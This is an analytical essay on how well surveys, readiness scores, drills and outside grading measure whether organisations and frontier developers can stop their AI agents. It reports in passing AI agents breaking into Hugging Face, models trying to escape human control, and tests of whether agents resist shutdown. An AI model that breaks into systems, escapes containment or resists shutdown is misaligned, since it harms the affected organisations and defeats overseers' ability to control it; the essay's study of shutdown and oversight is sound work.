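Ignorance is probably the most innocent reason for a wrong answer, as with the security manager who didn't know about the finance team's second agent. In the Kiteworks survey, 65% of organisations had discovered employees using unapproved AI tools in the past year. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) cites a survey by the security firm Delinea in which 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. Cequence adds that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that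 many of these left working credentials behind. Someone more senior may give a less accurate answer, because Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) describes a stark divide between executives' confidence in agents and the way employees use them. It is better to compare the answer with a list of every live credential, including those nobody has claimed.

Even people who know their systems well can interpret the same question differently. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that, in the survey Aembit sponsored, 49% of organisations relied on disabling an agent's identity or revoking its tokens, 42% on shutting down the computing environment it ran in, and 33% on changing its access policies in real time. Any of them could truthfully say that they can stop an agent. Help Net Security notes that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately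 but need more time to end the agent's session. If asked how quickly it can stop an agent, such an organisation might answer "one minute" or "one hour", depending on whether it thinks the question is about revoking credentials or ending the session.

The Kiteworks figures contain a similar puzzle. About 294 of its 459 organisations ran AI in production, and 23% of those, or roughly 68, had never tested their termination process. The other 226 or so gave some other answer, and some of them may have run partial tests or not known. But only about 96 organisations in the whole survey had a kill switch, so at least 130 of the 226 had none. If many of these had tested something, they must have had another kind of termination process in mind. "Tested" is also ambiguous. When Kiteworks reports that half of organisations in the Middle East and Africa have tested cutting off a third party's access,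 it means that they did so during an actual incident. That is good evidence that they can end access, but doing so may have been slow.

Small changes in wording can also create an apparent trend. In February 2026 Gravitee reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an agent. In its October survey, 52% reported having had one. Incidents may have become rarer, but leaving out suspected incidents would also lower the figure. Avoiding such ambiguity takes tedious drafting. For example, a question about how long it takes to stop agents needs to specify which agents it covers, when timing starts and what must have stopped before timing ends.

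Optimism is easiest to see when respondents' answers conflict. In the Cequence survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access that would do the job. At least 61% were therefore confident without having limited access in this way. Gravitee found that the share of leaders who felt "very prepared" for an agent incident fell from 47% in April to 29% in October, while the share of agents monitored and secured barely moved, from 56% to 57%. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face between the two surveys, and the news may have changed how people felt without changing what they could do. Asking when the last test took place, how many minutes it took and what went wrong is safer than asking how prepared people feel.

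None of those remedies removes the incentive to give false answers. A precise question makes a false answer easier to catch, but only if somebody checks, and a dishonest company can invent a test date as easily as it can tick a box. The strength of the incentive depends on who will read the answers. A security manager scoring her own company for her own use has little reason to inflate the score, and may even lower it if she wants a bigger budget. A supplier filling in HECVAT for a college that might buy its product has a strong incentive to answer generously. The same questionnaire can therefore be trustworthy in one setting but not the other, and it is safe to rely on in both only if someone inspects the answers and false ones carry some penalty.

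### What self-report is good for

When companies are under pressure to look good, their admissions of weakness are more believable than their claims of strength. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies can stop their agents within an hour. All 20 say they can, and so do half of the other 80, for any of the reasons above. Only 20 of the 60 "yes" answers are then correct, while all 40 "no" answers are. A buyer could reasonably act on the "no" answers without further checks and spend the whole inspection budget on checking the "yes" answers.

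The answer "never tested" is useful for the same reason. Few companies would give it falsely, and an assessor who receives it knows there is no record of operation to examine. The 23% figure for this answer in the Kiteworks survey is therefore more credible than the 21% figure for having a kill switch. If the 23% is wrong, it is more likely to be too low than too high.

What "we do not know" means depends on who says it. It may mean very little coming from an auditor in another building, but if the engineer who would have to carry out the stop says it, the company will be working out its procedure during the emergency, which adds to the time to stop. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents worldwide did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Even if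 many of those organisations do have such a document, it won't help staff who have never heard of it.

Filling in a questionnaire can also reveal that nobody is in charge. In both ISACA polls, 20% of respondents did not know who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 15% of respondents in the Aembit-sponsored survey were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unintended. Gravitee found that fewer than one organisation in ten had a named person formally accountable for what its agents do. A blank answer to "Who may stop this agent at three in the morning?" is hard to overlook, and a company can fill it in the same day without hiring anyone. The payment company could have put that question separately to its clerk, its finance manager and its on-call engineer. If they had named three different people,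 the company would have had warning of the half hour it later lost.

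## Does a readiness score measure what it claims to measure?

Checking a company's answers makes them more accurate, but a score built from accurate answers can still measure the wrong thing. The payment company could truthfully report an AI policy, trained staff and a full inventory, and still need 95 minutes to stop its agent.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things being scored. For companies, that gives

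reliability = variation due to real differences between companies / total variation in scores

A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between the organisations assessed. The rest comes from factors such as which assessor did the work and which files she saw. Validity depends on whether the real differences are in shutdown capability or in something else, such as tidy paperwork. Poor reliability limits validity. If only half the variation reflects real differences, the score can't be expected to correlate with time to stop more strongly than √0.5, or about 0.71, however good the questions are.

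A buyer would want to know whether the questions cover every part of a shutdown, whether assessors agree, whether the score matches the results of a measured shutdown, whether it predicts what happens in real emergencies, and whether it stays accurate once companies have a reason to raise it. Nobody appears to have published such tests for a shutdown-readiness score. Two searches of arXiv, where many AI researchers post their papers, and one of the wider web found none, though a vendor could have run one privately. For *AgentStripes* (2026), Naik, Poudel and colleagues ran 600 logged queries for work on evaluating AI agents. They examined maturity, readiness and governance models for agents and found none that came with a figure for how often its own assessors agreed on a level. The nearest evidence comes from broader scores for AI governance and security.

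### Do the questions cover stopping?

Coverage is the easiest property to check. Anyone can list the parts of shutdown capability (detection, decision, execution, confirmation, the share of agents reached, and residual activity) and cross out the ones the assessment's questions address.

*AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, describes an AI tool that scores an organisation from 0 to 5 on each of 30 controls. Control 27, on incident response, is the only one that names a kill switch, and it requires documentation of one. A control on continuous monitoring would help with detection, but none measures how long a stop takes. An organisation that fell from 4 to 0 on control 27 would lose four of 150 points, or less than 3%. That weighting is reasonable in a general compliance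 tool, but a reader can learn almost nothing from the total about whether the organisation can stop its AI system.

AgentStripes, which rates a released version of an agent on 40 capabilities and then assigns it one of eight levels, has a better question. Its "Emergency stop" item requires that a person can quickly halt the agent and that halting "actually stops the ongoing work". However, Naik and colleagues class this as an emerging practice, so it counts only when it raises the score. An agent with no emergency stop gets the same score as it would if the item were left out. A similar item, on whether someone can pause or stop a run from outside, does count against an agent that lacks it, but it isn't one of the gates that hold an agent at a low level. Naik and colleagues plan to count some emerging practices normally in the next version, but they don't name the emergency stop among them.

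An item can also measure something other than what its name suggests. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls that AI platforms can apply while a model is running, rates the readiness of an "off-switch". Its definition combines slowing down a user's access, suspending a customer, terminating the platform, and retiring a model version on a published timetable. It credits Amazon's AI platform with the standard procedures for retiring a service, including notice to customers and help with migration. Those procedures are useful in a planned withdrawal, but there is no time for them in an emergency.

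Some designers ask experts whether the questions look right. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) supports its framework for governing agents by matching its list of failures to published catalogues and by consulting three senior engineering managers, one of whom ships autonomous systems. It leaves a larger panel for later. Experts can spot a missing question about residual activity, but they can't tell from the questionnaire whether a company that scores well on such a question could actually recall a payment.

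### How often do two assessors agree?

Bhaladhare tried the tool on three invented organisations, with files of made-up policies, risk registers and monitoring data for each.

| Invented system | Intended maturity | Headline score | Tool's average over 30 controls | Two people's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public HR chatbot | Low and uneven | 23% | 16% | 20% |
| Internal helpdesk assistant | Moderate | 33% | 44% | 43% |
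| Bank's advisory tool | High | 71% | 81% | 78% |

The last two columns convert the thesis's averages out of 5 into percentages. Every column puts the organisations in the intended order, but the headline scores differ from the tool's own averages, by about ten points for two of the three. Missing files explain much of the bank's gap. In its detailed log, three controls scored 1 because the person running the tool had uploaded the wrong file or none at all. The controls the bank was supposed to have were the same either way, so that difference came from the uploads.

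An industry professional and a graduate student who had done security audits also scored all 90 controls (30 for each organisation) without seeing the tool's scores. They gave the same score on 65 controls (72.2%), and 23 of their 25 disagreements were by a single point.

That sounds respectable, but two assessors would agree some of the time even if neither read the evidence. If both give mostly 4s, they will often both give a 4. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

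kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the assessors agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. With 50% agreement expected by chance, 72.2% agreement gives a kappa of (0.722 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Bhaladhare doesn't report kappa, but the thesis gives enough detail to calculate chance agreement for the bank. The professional gave the bank six 3s, twenty-two 4s and two 5s, and the student gave it eight 3s, sixteen 4s and six 5s. Chance agreement is therefore (6 × 8 + 22 × 16 + 2 × 6) / 30², or about 46%. If the two also agreed on 72.2% of the bank's controls, their kappa was about 0.49.

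Kappa would probably be higher across all three organisations, because both people gave mostly low scores to the chatbot and mostly high ones to the bank, which makes chance agreement less likely. But Bhaladhare designed the three to be far apart. Real suppliers bidding for the same contract may all score between 60% and 80%, which would make them harder to tell apart.

Naik and colleagues adopt 0.667 as the lowest value of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, that supports even tentative conclusions. Ordinary kappa is stricter because it counts scores of 3 and 4 as the same disagreement as scores of 0 and 5. A version that gave partial credit for near misses would show higher agreement between these assessors. Yet a near miss can decide the result if the assessment requires a minimum score. If a company needs a 3 on stopping, and one assessor gives it a 3 while the other gives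 it a 2, it passes with the first and fails with the second.

Bhaladhare's setup for the comparison is a bigger worry than the choice of statistic. Both assessors knew Bhaladhare personally and had the files that listed the expected score range for each control. Seeing the same expected ranges makes assessors more likely to agree. Nobody has those ranges in a real assessment, so the 72.2% agreement may well be higher than the tool's users would achieve.

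Assessors can also agree on a wrong score. On the tool's written scale, a claim with no documents behind it scores 1. Both assessors gave the chatbot a 3 on privacy and a 3 on adversarial testing, although the only evidence submitted for either was an undocumented claim. These count as two agreements, but both scores should have been 1. Bhaladhare attributes the higher scores to practitioner judgement and suggests adjusting the tool to score more generously. That would be a mistake for shutdown, because "yes, we can stop it" is a plausible claim that needs to be backed by a document or, better, a test.

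The thesis also reports 81.1% agreement between the tool and the two people, which it describes as comparing favourably with the 72.2% between the people themselves. But the people's scores had to match exactly to count as agreement, while the tool's score only had to be within half a point of their average. If the people gave a 3 and a 4, for example, a 3 or a 4 from the tool counted as agreement.

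### Same company, different folder

AgentStripes uses AI models as judges, and its results suggest that the choice of evidence matters more than the choice of judge. Naik and colleagues applied it to 30 public agent projects. When the judges rescored the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges saw a different selection of files from the same projects. All five authors work at Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru, and they deserve credit for publishing a result that counts against their own assessment method.

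An assessor of shutdown readiness faces the same problem, because she sees the evidence the company chooses to give her. Having two assessors review the same evidence tests only whether they interpret it the same way. To test the whole assessment, each would have to collect her own evidence, choosing whom to interview and which agents to examine. This costs more, which may be why so few people do it.

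Assessors can also have high overall agreement but disagree about the cases that matter. Suppose two assessors each examine 100 companies and each fail ten of them. They agree on 90 companies, but both fail only five. Each of the other ten companies passes with one assessor and fails with the other. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, the same as before despite the much higher raw agreement. Naik and colleagues note that such lopsided results lower chance-corrected measures, and they also report how well judges agree on failures. Agreement on failures is more useful to a buyer. It is 50% here, meaning that when one assessor fails a company, the other does so only half the time.

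A scorer may instead report internal consistency, which shows whether answers to related questions rise and fall together. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026), which validated questionnaires on 601 working leaders, reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 for its governance and evaluation scale, where 1 is the maximum. That is a good result for a leadership questionnaire, but it would be less reassuring for a shutdown score, because a manager who flatters the company on every question also gives consistent answers. Performance at the different stages of a stop also needn't rise and fall together. The payment company was slow to decide but quick to execute, and an accurate score should show both.

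### Does the score match a real stop?

One of the invented bank's documents describes a tested kill switch, and the tool gave control 27 a 4, although neither the bank nor its agent existed. Invented cases are useful because the designer knows the intended answer, can plant gaps on purpose and doesn't have to persuade a company to hand over confidential files. They can show whether a tool reads documents sensibly, but not whether the documents are true, because there is nothing else to check them against. Bhaladhare accepts that results on real evidence may differ, and puts testing on real organisations first among the next steps.

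*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) went further by applying its framework to two working systems, a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a government agency. Two cases are too few for statistics, but examining a working system can at least reveal where it differs from its documentation.

CWS claims to have calibrated its four tiers against real organisations. The tiers run from 0 to 22, 23 to 45, 46 to 67 and 68 to 90, which are quarters of the 90-point scale, as near as whole numbers allow, and an obvious way to divide it without any data. Real organisations could happen to divide at those points, but CWS would need to show that they do. Ivey Business School's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic*, the score that combines reversibility, stewardship and criticality, similarly divides a scale of 0 to 3 at 1 and 2. It does not claim to be calibrated,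 and it sensibly tells leaders to fill it in separately and treat large differences between their answers as a warning. To calibrate a shutdown score, a vendor would have to show, for example, that companies in the top tier take a median of 15 minutes to stop their agents, and those in the bottom tier three hours.

When designers do publish a comparison, they tend to compare the score with something readily available, such as official texts or expert ratings. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) compared readiness on ten requirements with how often three official texts mentioned auditing and accountability under each requirement. The correlation was 0.214. With only ten requirements, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the true correlation could plausibly be moderately negative, strongly positive or zero. Even a high correlation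 would only have shown that the score was related to how often those texts mentioned the two topics. Naik and colleagues cite another framework, CLEAR, whose composite score correlated at 0.83 with the readiness ratings of 15 people who manage deployments. This strong correlation shows that the score matches expert opinion, but the experts may overlook the same problems that the score misses.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, and his index combines an agent's behaviour in tests with evidence on its context, compliance and governance, including incident response and rollback. He reports that agents with lower scores failed more often on test cases they hadn't seen before. But ProofAgent's own software produced both the behavioural part of the score and the failures that the score predicted. The result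 suggests that the index can predict which agents will do badly in ProofAgent's tests, but it doesn't show that a company with a high governance score could stop an agent.

### Why emergencies make a poor yardstick

The obvious way to test a score is to check whether companies that score well do better in real emergencies, but this would take a very long time. Suppose that one company in 50 has a serious AI emergency each year, and that low scorers fail to stop the system in time in 40% of emergencies and high scorers in 20%. A researcher would need about 80 emergencies in each group to have a good chance of detecting even this large difference. Collecting 160 emergencies would mean following 1,000 companies for eight years, and by then hardly any of them would still be running the agents that the assessors had scored.

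The number of emergencies a company has also depends on how many agents it runs. A company with 500 agents will have more emergencies than one with five, even if it is much better at ending them. *Analyzing medical device connectivity and its effect on cyber security* found a similar pattern in 16 German hospitals, six of which had been attacked by June 2019. The correlation between how extensively a hospital had networked its devices and attacks was 0.53. With so few hospitals, the confidence interval is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.81, but the direction makes sense because more connected devices give attackers more targets.

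Better monitoring also makes a company's record look worse, because the company notices incidents that others miss. A company that gets a low score may use it to fix the problem, which makes the score turn out wrong.

A single search of PubMed found no study comparing commercial security ratings with breaches, but PubMed is a medical index and few security researchers publish there. Establishing how well the ratings predict breaches would require a proper review of the security literature.

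Smaller stops may be common enough to study. Most of the leaders in Gravitee's survey reported one, and if their companies kept logs, researchers could measure how long each stage took. But the incidents would differ in difficulty, and the companies with the best logs would probably be better prepared than the rest.

A drill avoids most of these difficulties. The assessor chooses the fault, knows exactly when it began, and can give every company the same one. She doesn't have to wait for an accident, and within minutes she has a measured result rather than an opinion. A drill is still an imitation. Staff may guess that they are being tested, a planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural one, and no company will let an assessor send a million in real money to the wrong account. One drill is also only a single measurement from one day. Even so, it measures what the score is supposed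 to describe, which none of the comparisons above does.

Assessors need to take particular care to test detection, because a drill that begins with a phone call telling staff to stop the agent skips it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills that test whether people rely too heavily on mistaken AI advice. The payment company could run a similar drill by planting a wrong supplier record and timing how long the clerk takes to question it.

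The stop order itself has to look genuine. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests whether AI agents obey a shutdown request, inserts the request into recordings of agents at work and gives the agent a way to verify it. Without a way to verify the request, an agent that keeps working might be resisting shutdown or might reasonably doubt that the order is real. Similarly, if an unfamiliar assessor orders an engineer to cut off the bank connection and he spends ten minutes checking who she is, his response time reflects reasonable caution as well as how quickly he can carry out the order.

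### What happens when the score starts to matter?

A readiness score may stop tracking shutdown capability once contracts depend on it. Suppose the payment company learns that its biggest customer wants a score of 80. It writes a shutdown procedure, names an owner and buys a dashboard, and its score rises from 55 to 82. If the clerk still can't reach anyone who is allowed to stop the agent, the next bad payment run will also last 95 minutes.

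Bhaladhare's thesis lists this weakness among its limits. The scale rewards formal documents and tracked metrics, so an organisation that produces a lot of correct but empty paperwork could score higher than it deserves. The helpdesk case partly tested this, since each of its documents contained one deliberate gap and the tool mostly kept its scores to 2 or 3. Real paperwork can have subtler gaps, and a company that has read the scoring guide can write documents to suit it.

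Naik and colleagues include more defences against cheating. An agent can earn at most two of the seven stripes on documents and code alone. To earn more, its developer must show the safety behaviours in actual runs, and the assessor repeats a random sample of those runs where the agent can be run. A developer who successfully fakes the runs can still earn no more than four stripes, because the higher levels require a test that others can repeat or that the assessor carries out. These rules are sensible, but nobody has tested them on a developer who was trying to cheat. All 30 projects were public code, scored without their developers taking part, and none earned more than two stripes.

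The best protection is to score the drill itself, because a company that practises for it gets better at stopping its AI systems. But if every drill involves stopping the payment agent on a weekday morning, the company may not get better at stopping other agents, or at stopping that one at other times.

### A study that could settle it

A regulator, or a vendor with a few hundred customers, could test a shutdown score within a year by studying companies that deploy agents. Frontier model developers are too few for a correlation to mean much, so each would need its own tests.

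The researchers would take a random sample of 60 companies whose agents can send money, change records or contact customers, and report how many refused to take part. A sample of volunteers would be biased, since companies that expect to fail won't volunteer. Two assessors with no ties to the company or the vendor would score each company separately. Each would gather their own evidence, without seeing the other's scores or any expected range. The researchers would then calculate a kappa for each question and how often the assessors agreed on a failure.

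Within a month of the scoring, each company would face an unannounced drill. Two senior people would know the week but not the hour, and could call off the drill. The researchers would plant a fault that makes an agent send one-cent payments to an account they control. They would time each stage of stopping the agent, then check which copies of it were still running and which payments were still in transit. A company that hadn't stopped the agent after four hours would count as the slowest.

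Finally, they would correlate the score with time to stop, using ranks so that a few very slow companies don't dominate. A good score should give a clearly negative correlation, with high scores going with short times. The size of the sample decides how much the answer is worth. If the correlation came out at −0.5, the approximate 95% intervals would be:

| Companies | Interval around a correlation of −0.5 |
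|---|---|
| 20 | −0.77 to −0.07 |
| 60 | −0.67 to −0.28 |
| 200 | −0.60 to −0.39 |

With 20 companies, the researchers couldn't tell whether the score is very useful or nearly worthless, but with 60 they could at least rule out worthless. They should publish their study plan and analysis plan before they start, as Naik and colleagues intend to do for AgentStripes, and the seller of the score shouldn't be able to withhold the result. Repeating the drills a year later, once customers have begun to ask for the score, would show whether it still works when companies are trying to raise it. If scores have risen but stopping times haven't fallen, companies have learned to pass the assessment.

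Before the drill, the researchers should also ask every company when it last stopped an agent and how many minutes that took. If the answers predict the drill results as well as the full questionnaire does, buyers can ask these two questions themselves instead of paying for an assessment.

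## What do outside graders learn from published documents?

The study just described would need companies to agree to a drill. Outsiders who grade frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced AI models, seldom get that much cooperation. They work mainly from what the developers publish, such as safety policies, technical reports and blog posts. Most of these graders are non-profits or academics. They don't need a developer's permission to grade it, and they publish the result, flattering or not.

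In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI, released the grading that comes closest to covering shutdown. It marked Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI out of 5 on six practices from its own standard, using only public material. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), the practices include logging and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, pausing them after a rise in flagged behaviour, and bringing in independent reviewers. Another is a containment plan for a model that tries to escape human control. Under Guidelight's definition, as reported by the business magazine Inc. Russia, the company writes this plan in advance and sets out which permissions staff will revoke, who may go on working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut the model down completely. Such a plan would settle in advance much of what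 staff might otherwise argue about at the decision stage.

OpenAI got the highest mark, 3 out of 5, although it had published no formal plan for future incidents. Guidelight credited it with repeatedly pausing work, including internal deployment and training, after safety incidents, and with describing what had to happen before work resumed. Anthropic and Meta got the lowest marks for the containment plan.

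Giving credit for real pauses is sensible, since they are better evidence than a policy, but a developer that has had no incident has no pauses to show unless it holds drills and publishes the results. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist, linked OpenAI's improved mark to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI disclosed more about how it isolates misbehaving models. Adler used to work at OpenAI, but anyone who doubts the marks can check the public material behind them.

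### What the graders read, and how they mark it

Three other gradings show the range of methods. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies that made eight promises to the US government from 2023 onwards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the policies in which developers explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks.

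| Grader | Companies | Evidence | Marking | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelight | 5 | Public material | Marks out of 5 on six practices | No mark above 3 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Public material up to 3 June 2026, and a survey that five companies answered | Seven experts give letter grades in six domains | C+ to F |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | What the companies had published by the end of 2024 | Yes or no on 30 indicators | 83% to 13% |
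| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 12 | Published safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | 34% to 8% |

Wang and colleagues have the strictest rule on evidence. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and gave a 1 only if the company's own publications showed that it had done what the indicator required. They consider this fair because companies can control their scores by deciding what to publish. A company can therefore also raise its score by publishing more, without changing its practices. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 52%.

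The Future of Life Institute relies more on judgement. Its seven panelists, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, read a file on each company and decide how much weight to give each indicator. Experts can notice problems that a yes-or-no question would miss. But the institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the panelists agreed.

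Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition to C in summer 2026, when its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+ on the American scale that the institute uses. The institute had also added two indicators since the winter, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and one on military use, so a company's overall grade could have changed even if its behaviour had not.

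### How much of a grade is about stopping?

The 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used cover topics such as testing, watermarks and protecting children, because the companies' promises were about those topics. None covers whether a company can stop a model, so OpenAI's 83% does not measure its shutdown capability. The study matters here only as an early example of the method.

The Index comes closer in its Existential Safety domain, where one of four indicators covers internal monitoring and control. Companies score lowest in this domain. The institute states in its summary that no company exceeds C−, but the highest grade in its table is a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. Reviewers doubted the methods companies rely on most, such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, because "detection is not prevention".

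A low grade in Existential Safety has little effect on the overall result. The published figures fit a simple average of the six domains, which would make each count for a sixth. Anthropic's D+ in Existential Safety means it scored below 1.7, where C− begins. If the panel had given it zero in that domain, its overall score would have fallen by less than 1.7 / 6 = 0.28, from 2.66 to no lower than 2.38, and its overall grade would still have been C+, the highest in the Index.

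For readers interested in whether a company can stop an AI system, the institute's comments are more useful than its grades. The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Both comments concern what Perez calls interruption authority, and a customer or regulator could ask the relevant company about either one directly.

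The detailed score sheets have the same problem as the overall grades. In the Future of Life Institute's score sheet *Risk Governance* (July 2025), defined procedures for escalating incidents count for 1/64, or about 1.6%, of a company's safety framework score.

### No plan, or no published plan?

When Guidelight finds no containment plan, the company may have no plan or an unpublished one. Even when a grader finds a plan, the company's staff may never have rehearsed it.

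Suppose that 60 of 100 developers have a containment plan, and that half of those 60 have rehearsed it. Thirty percent of the developers who have rehearsed their plan publish it, and so do 30% of those who haven't.

| | Rehearsed plan | Unrehearsed plan | No plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published a plan | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Published nothing | 21 | 21 | 40 | 82 |

A grader who finds a published plan knows that the developer has one, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone has rehearsed it. Finding no published plan lowers the grader's estimate that one exists only from 60% to 51% (42 / 82). Of the 30 developers with a rehearsed plan, 21 get the bottom mark, while nine developers that have never tried theirs get a good one.

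The result depends heavily on how many companies publish. If 90% of the developers with a plan published it, 46 would have published nothing, and only six of those (13%) would have a plan. A missing document is therefore much better evidence that none exists when companies normally publish it or have promised to. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, by December 2025 twenty companies had agreed to publish a frontier safety policy and twelve had done so. If one of the twenty hasn't published a policy, it has broken its promise, whatever it does in private, but that promise doesn't require it to publish a containment plan.

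Wang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Eleven of their 16 companies scored 0% on protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not disclosing how it protects its weights. Some of the eleven hardly develop models. The researchers also warn that companies take documents down or make them hard to find on their websites, so a company can score 0% because the search missed an existing document.

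Security is also a fair reason to withhold parts of a containment plan. A list of the credentials that staff would revoke first might help an attacker, or a model that had read it. Publishing that a plan exists, who can invoke it and when staff last rehearsed it seems much less dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute's findings show that a company's documents can differ greatly from its practice. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has no published safety framework and got an F for governance, yet the institute credits it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". The panel may have learned of this from the institute's survey, which Z.ai and four other companies answered. In the July 2025 score sheet, xAI earned 75% for its escalation procedures, the same as Anthropic. A year later the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting a breached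 risk threshold to a decision about deployment. xAI may have got worse in the meantime, or its written procedures may never have had much effect. Google DeepMind scored 0% for escalation on the same sheet. Google has run large online services for decades and surely has some way of escalating an incident, so the score probably reflects what it had published.

Graders can't make up for what published documents leave out by reading them more carefully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that even the best outside assessments so far have lacked auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist, co-authored the paper, so he presumably knows what his own method can't establish.

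### What the companies replied

Asking a company is the easiest way to find out whether it has an unpublished plan. Inc. Russia reports what four of the five companies said about Guidelight's findings.

OpenAI gave the most informative answer. It said it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline completely, and that it has used this process. The pauses it has announced support the claim that it has used the process, but OpenAI didn't say in its answer how long the process took or whether it reached every copy of the model.

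Google said the report didn't reflect the full extent of its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk. Anthropic said that if it found a model trying to get around its controls, it would carry out a risk assessment to decide whether containment was appropriate. Some judgement is unavoidable, since a false alarm shouldn't take a model away from all its users. But a company that waits for an alarm to start its assessment has to make the hardest decision during the emergency, which a containment plan is supposed to prevent. Guidelight also noted that Anthropic didn't mention restricting deployment as a possible response to such an incident in its August risk report.

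Lawyers may have advised Google and Meta to stay silent, so their silence isn't necessarily an admission. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told reporters that a company that breaks a very specific public promise may face a lawsuit for misleading advertising. This risk explains why a company might not publish its whole plan, but it doesn't explain as well why a company would refuse to say whether it has one. The silence should therefore lower our confidence a little.

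### Same company, different marks

| Company | Guidelight, containment plan | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, Existential Safety | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 out of 5, the highest | C | D+ | 83%, the highest |
| Anthropic | Lowest, with Meta | C+, the highest | D+ | At least 60% |
| Google | In between | C | D | At least 60% |
| Meta | Lowest, with Anthropic | D+ | F | At least 60% |
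| xAI | In between | F | F | Not included |

The graders disagree most about Anthropic. It leads the Index and also comes first in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but shares last place for its containment plan. xAI, which failed the Index, did better than Anthropic on the plan. The graders were answering different questions, so their disagreement doesn't count against the scores as it did in the previous section, where assessors were answering the same one. A company can earn good marks for a long and detailed policy on how it tests its models, yet publish little about what it would do if one got out of control. The graders' evidence also covers different periods, since the Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and the disclosures that raised OpenAI's mark with Guidelight.

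Averaging these grades would therefore be a mistake, as would using a high rank in one to dismiss a low rank in another. A top rank can also come with a low score. Anthropic's safety framework scored 34%, the highest of twelve, and the median was 18%. The graders mostly agree on the question of stopping. The best grade any company received was a D+ from one and 3 out of 5 from the other, and Guidelight concluded that public evidence shows few containment protocols ready for an emergency.

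### What the grades are good for

Published grades let readers compare companies that describe themselves in very different terms. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so it can also compare each company with its own past. That comparison produced what is probably its most useful finding about stopping: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A reader who saw only the latest policies could easily miss the change. Documents are the right evidence for this finding because it concerns what the companies promised, not what they can do.

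The effect of public pressure is harder to measure. The trade press has covered Guidelight's findings, for example in SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*, and reporters got four large companies to respond on a subject they had published very little about. According to the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after press reports, which suggests that public embarrassment can push companies to disclose more. The institute also notes that five developers have published fuller safety frameworks, but with American and European legal deadlines approaching, as it points out, the law may have contributed more to that change than the graders did.

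Wang and colleagues want future commitments to be precise enough for the public to verify, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each one. Li's warning gives companies a reason to be less precise, because more precise promises are easier to sue over. Developers could avoid much of this conflict by publishing results instead of promises. For example, a company could report, "In March we rehearsed a full shutdown of our internal agents, which took 50 minutes and missed two of them." That statement would not commit the company to anything in the future, and a grader would learn more from it than from an untested containment plan.

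## What did the real shutdowns and failed containments of 2026 show?

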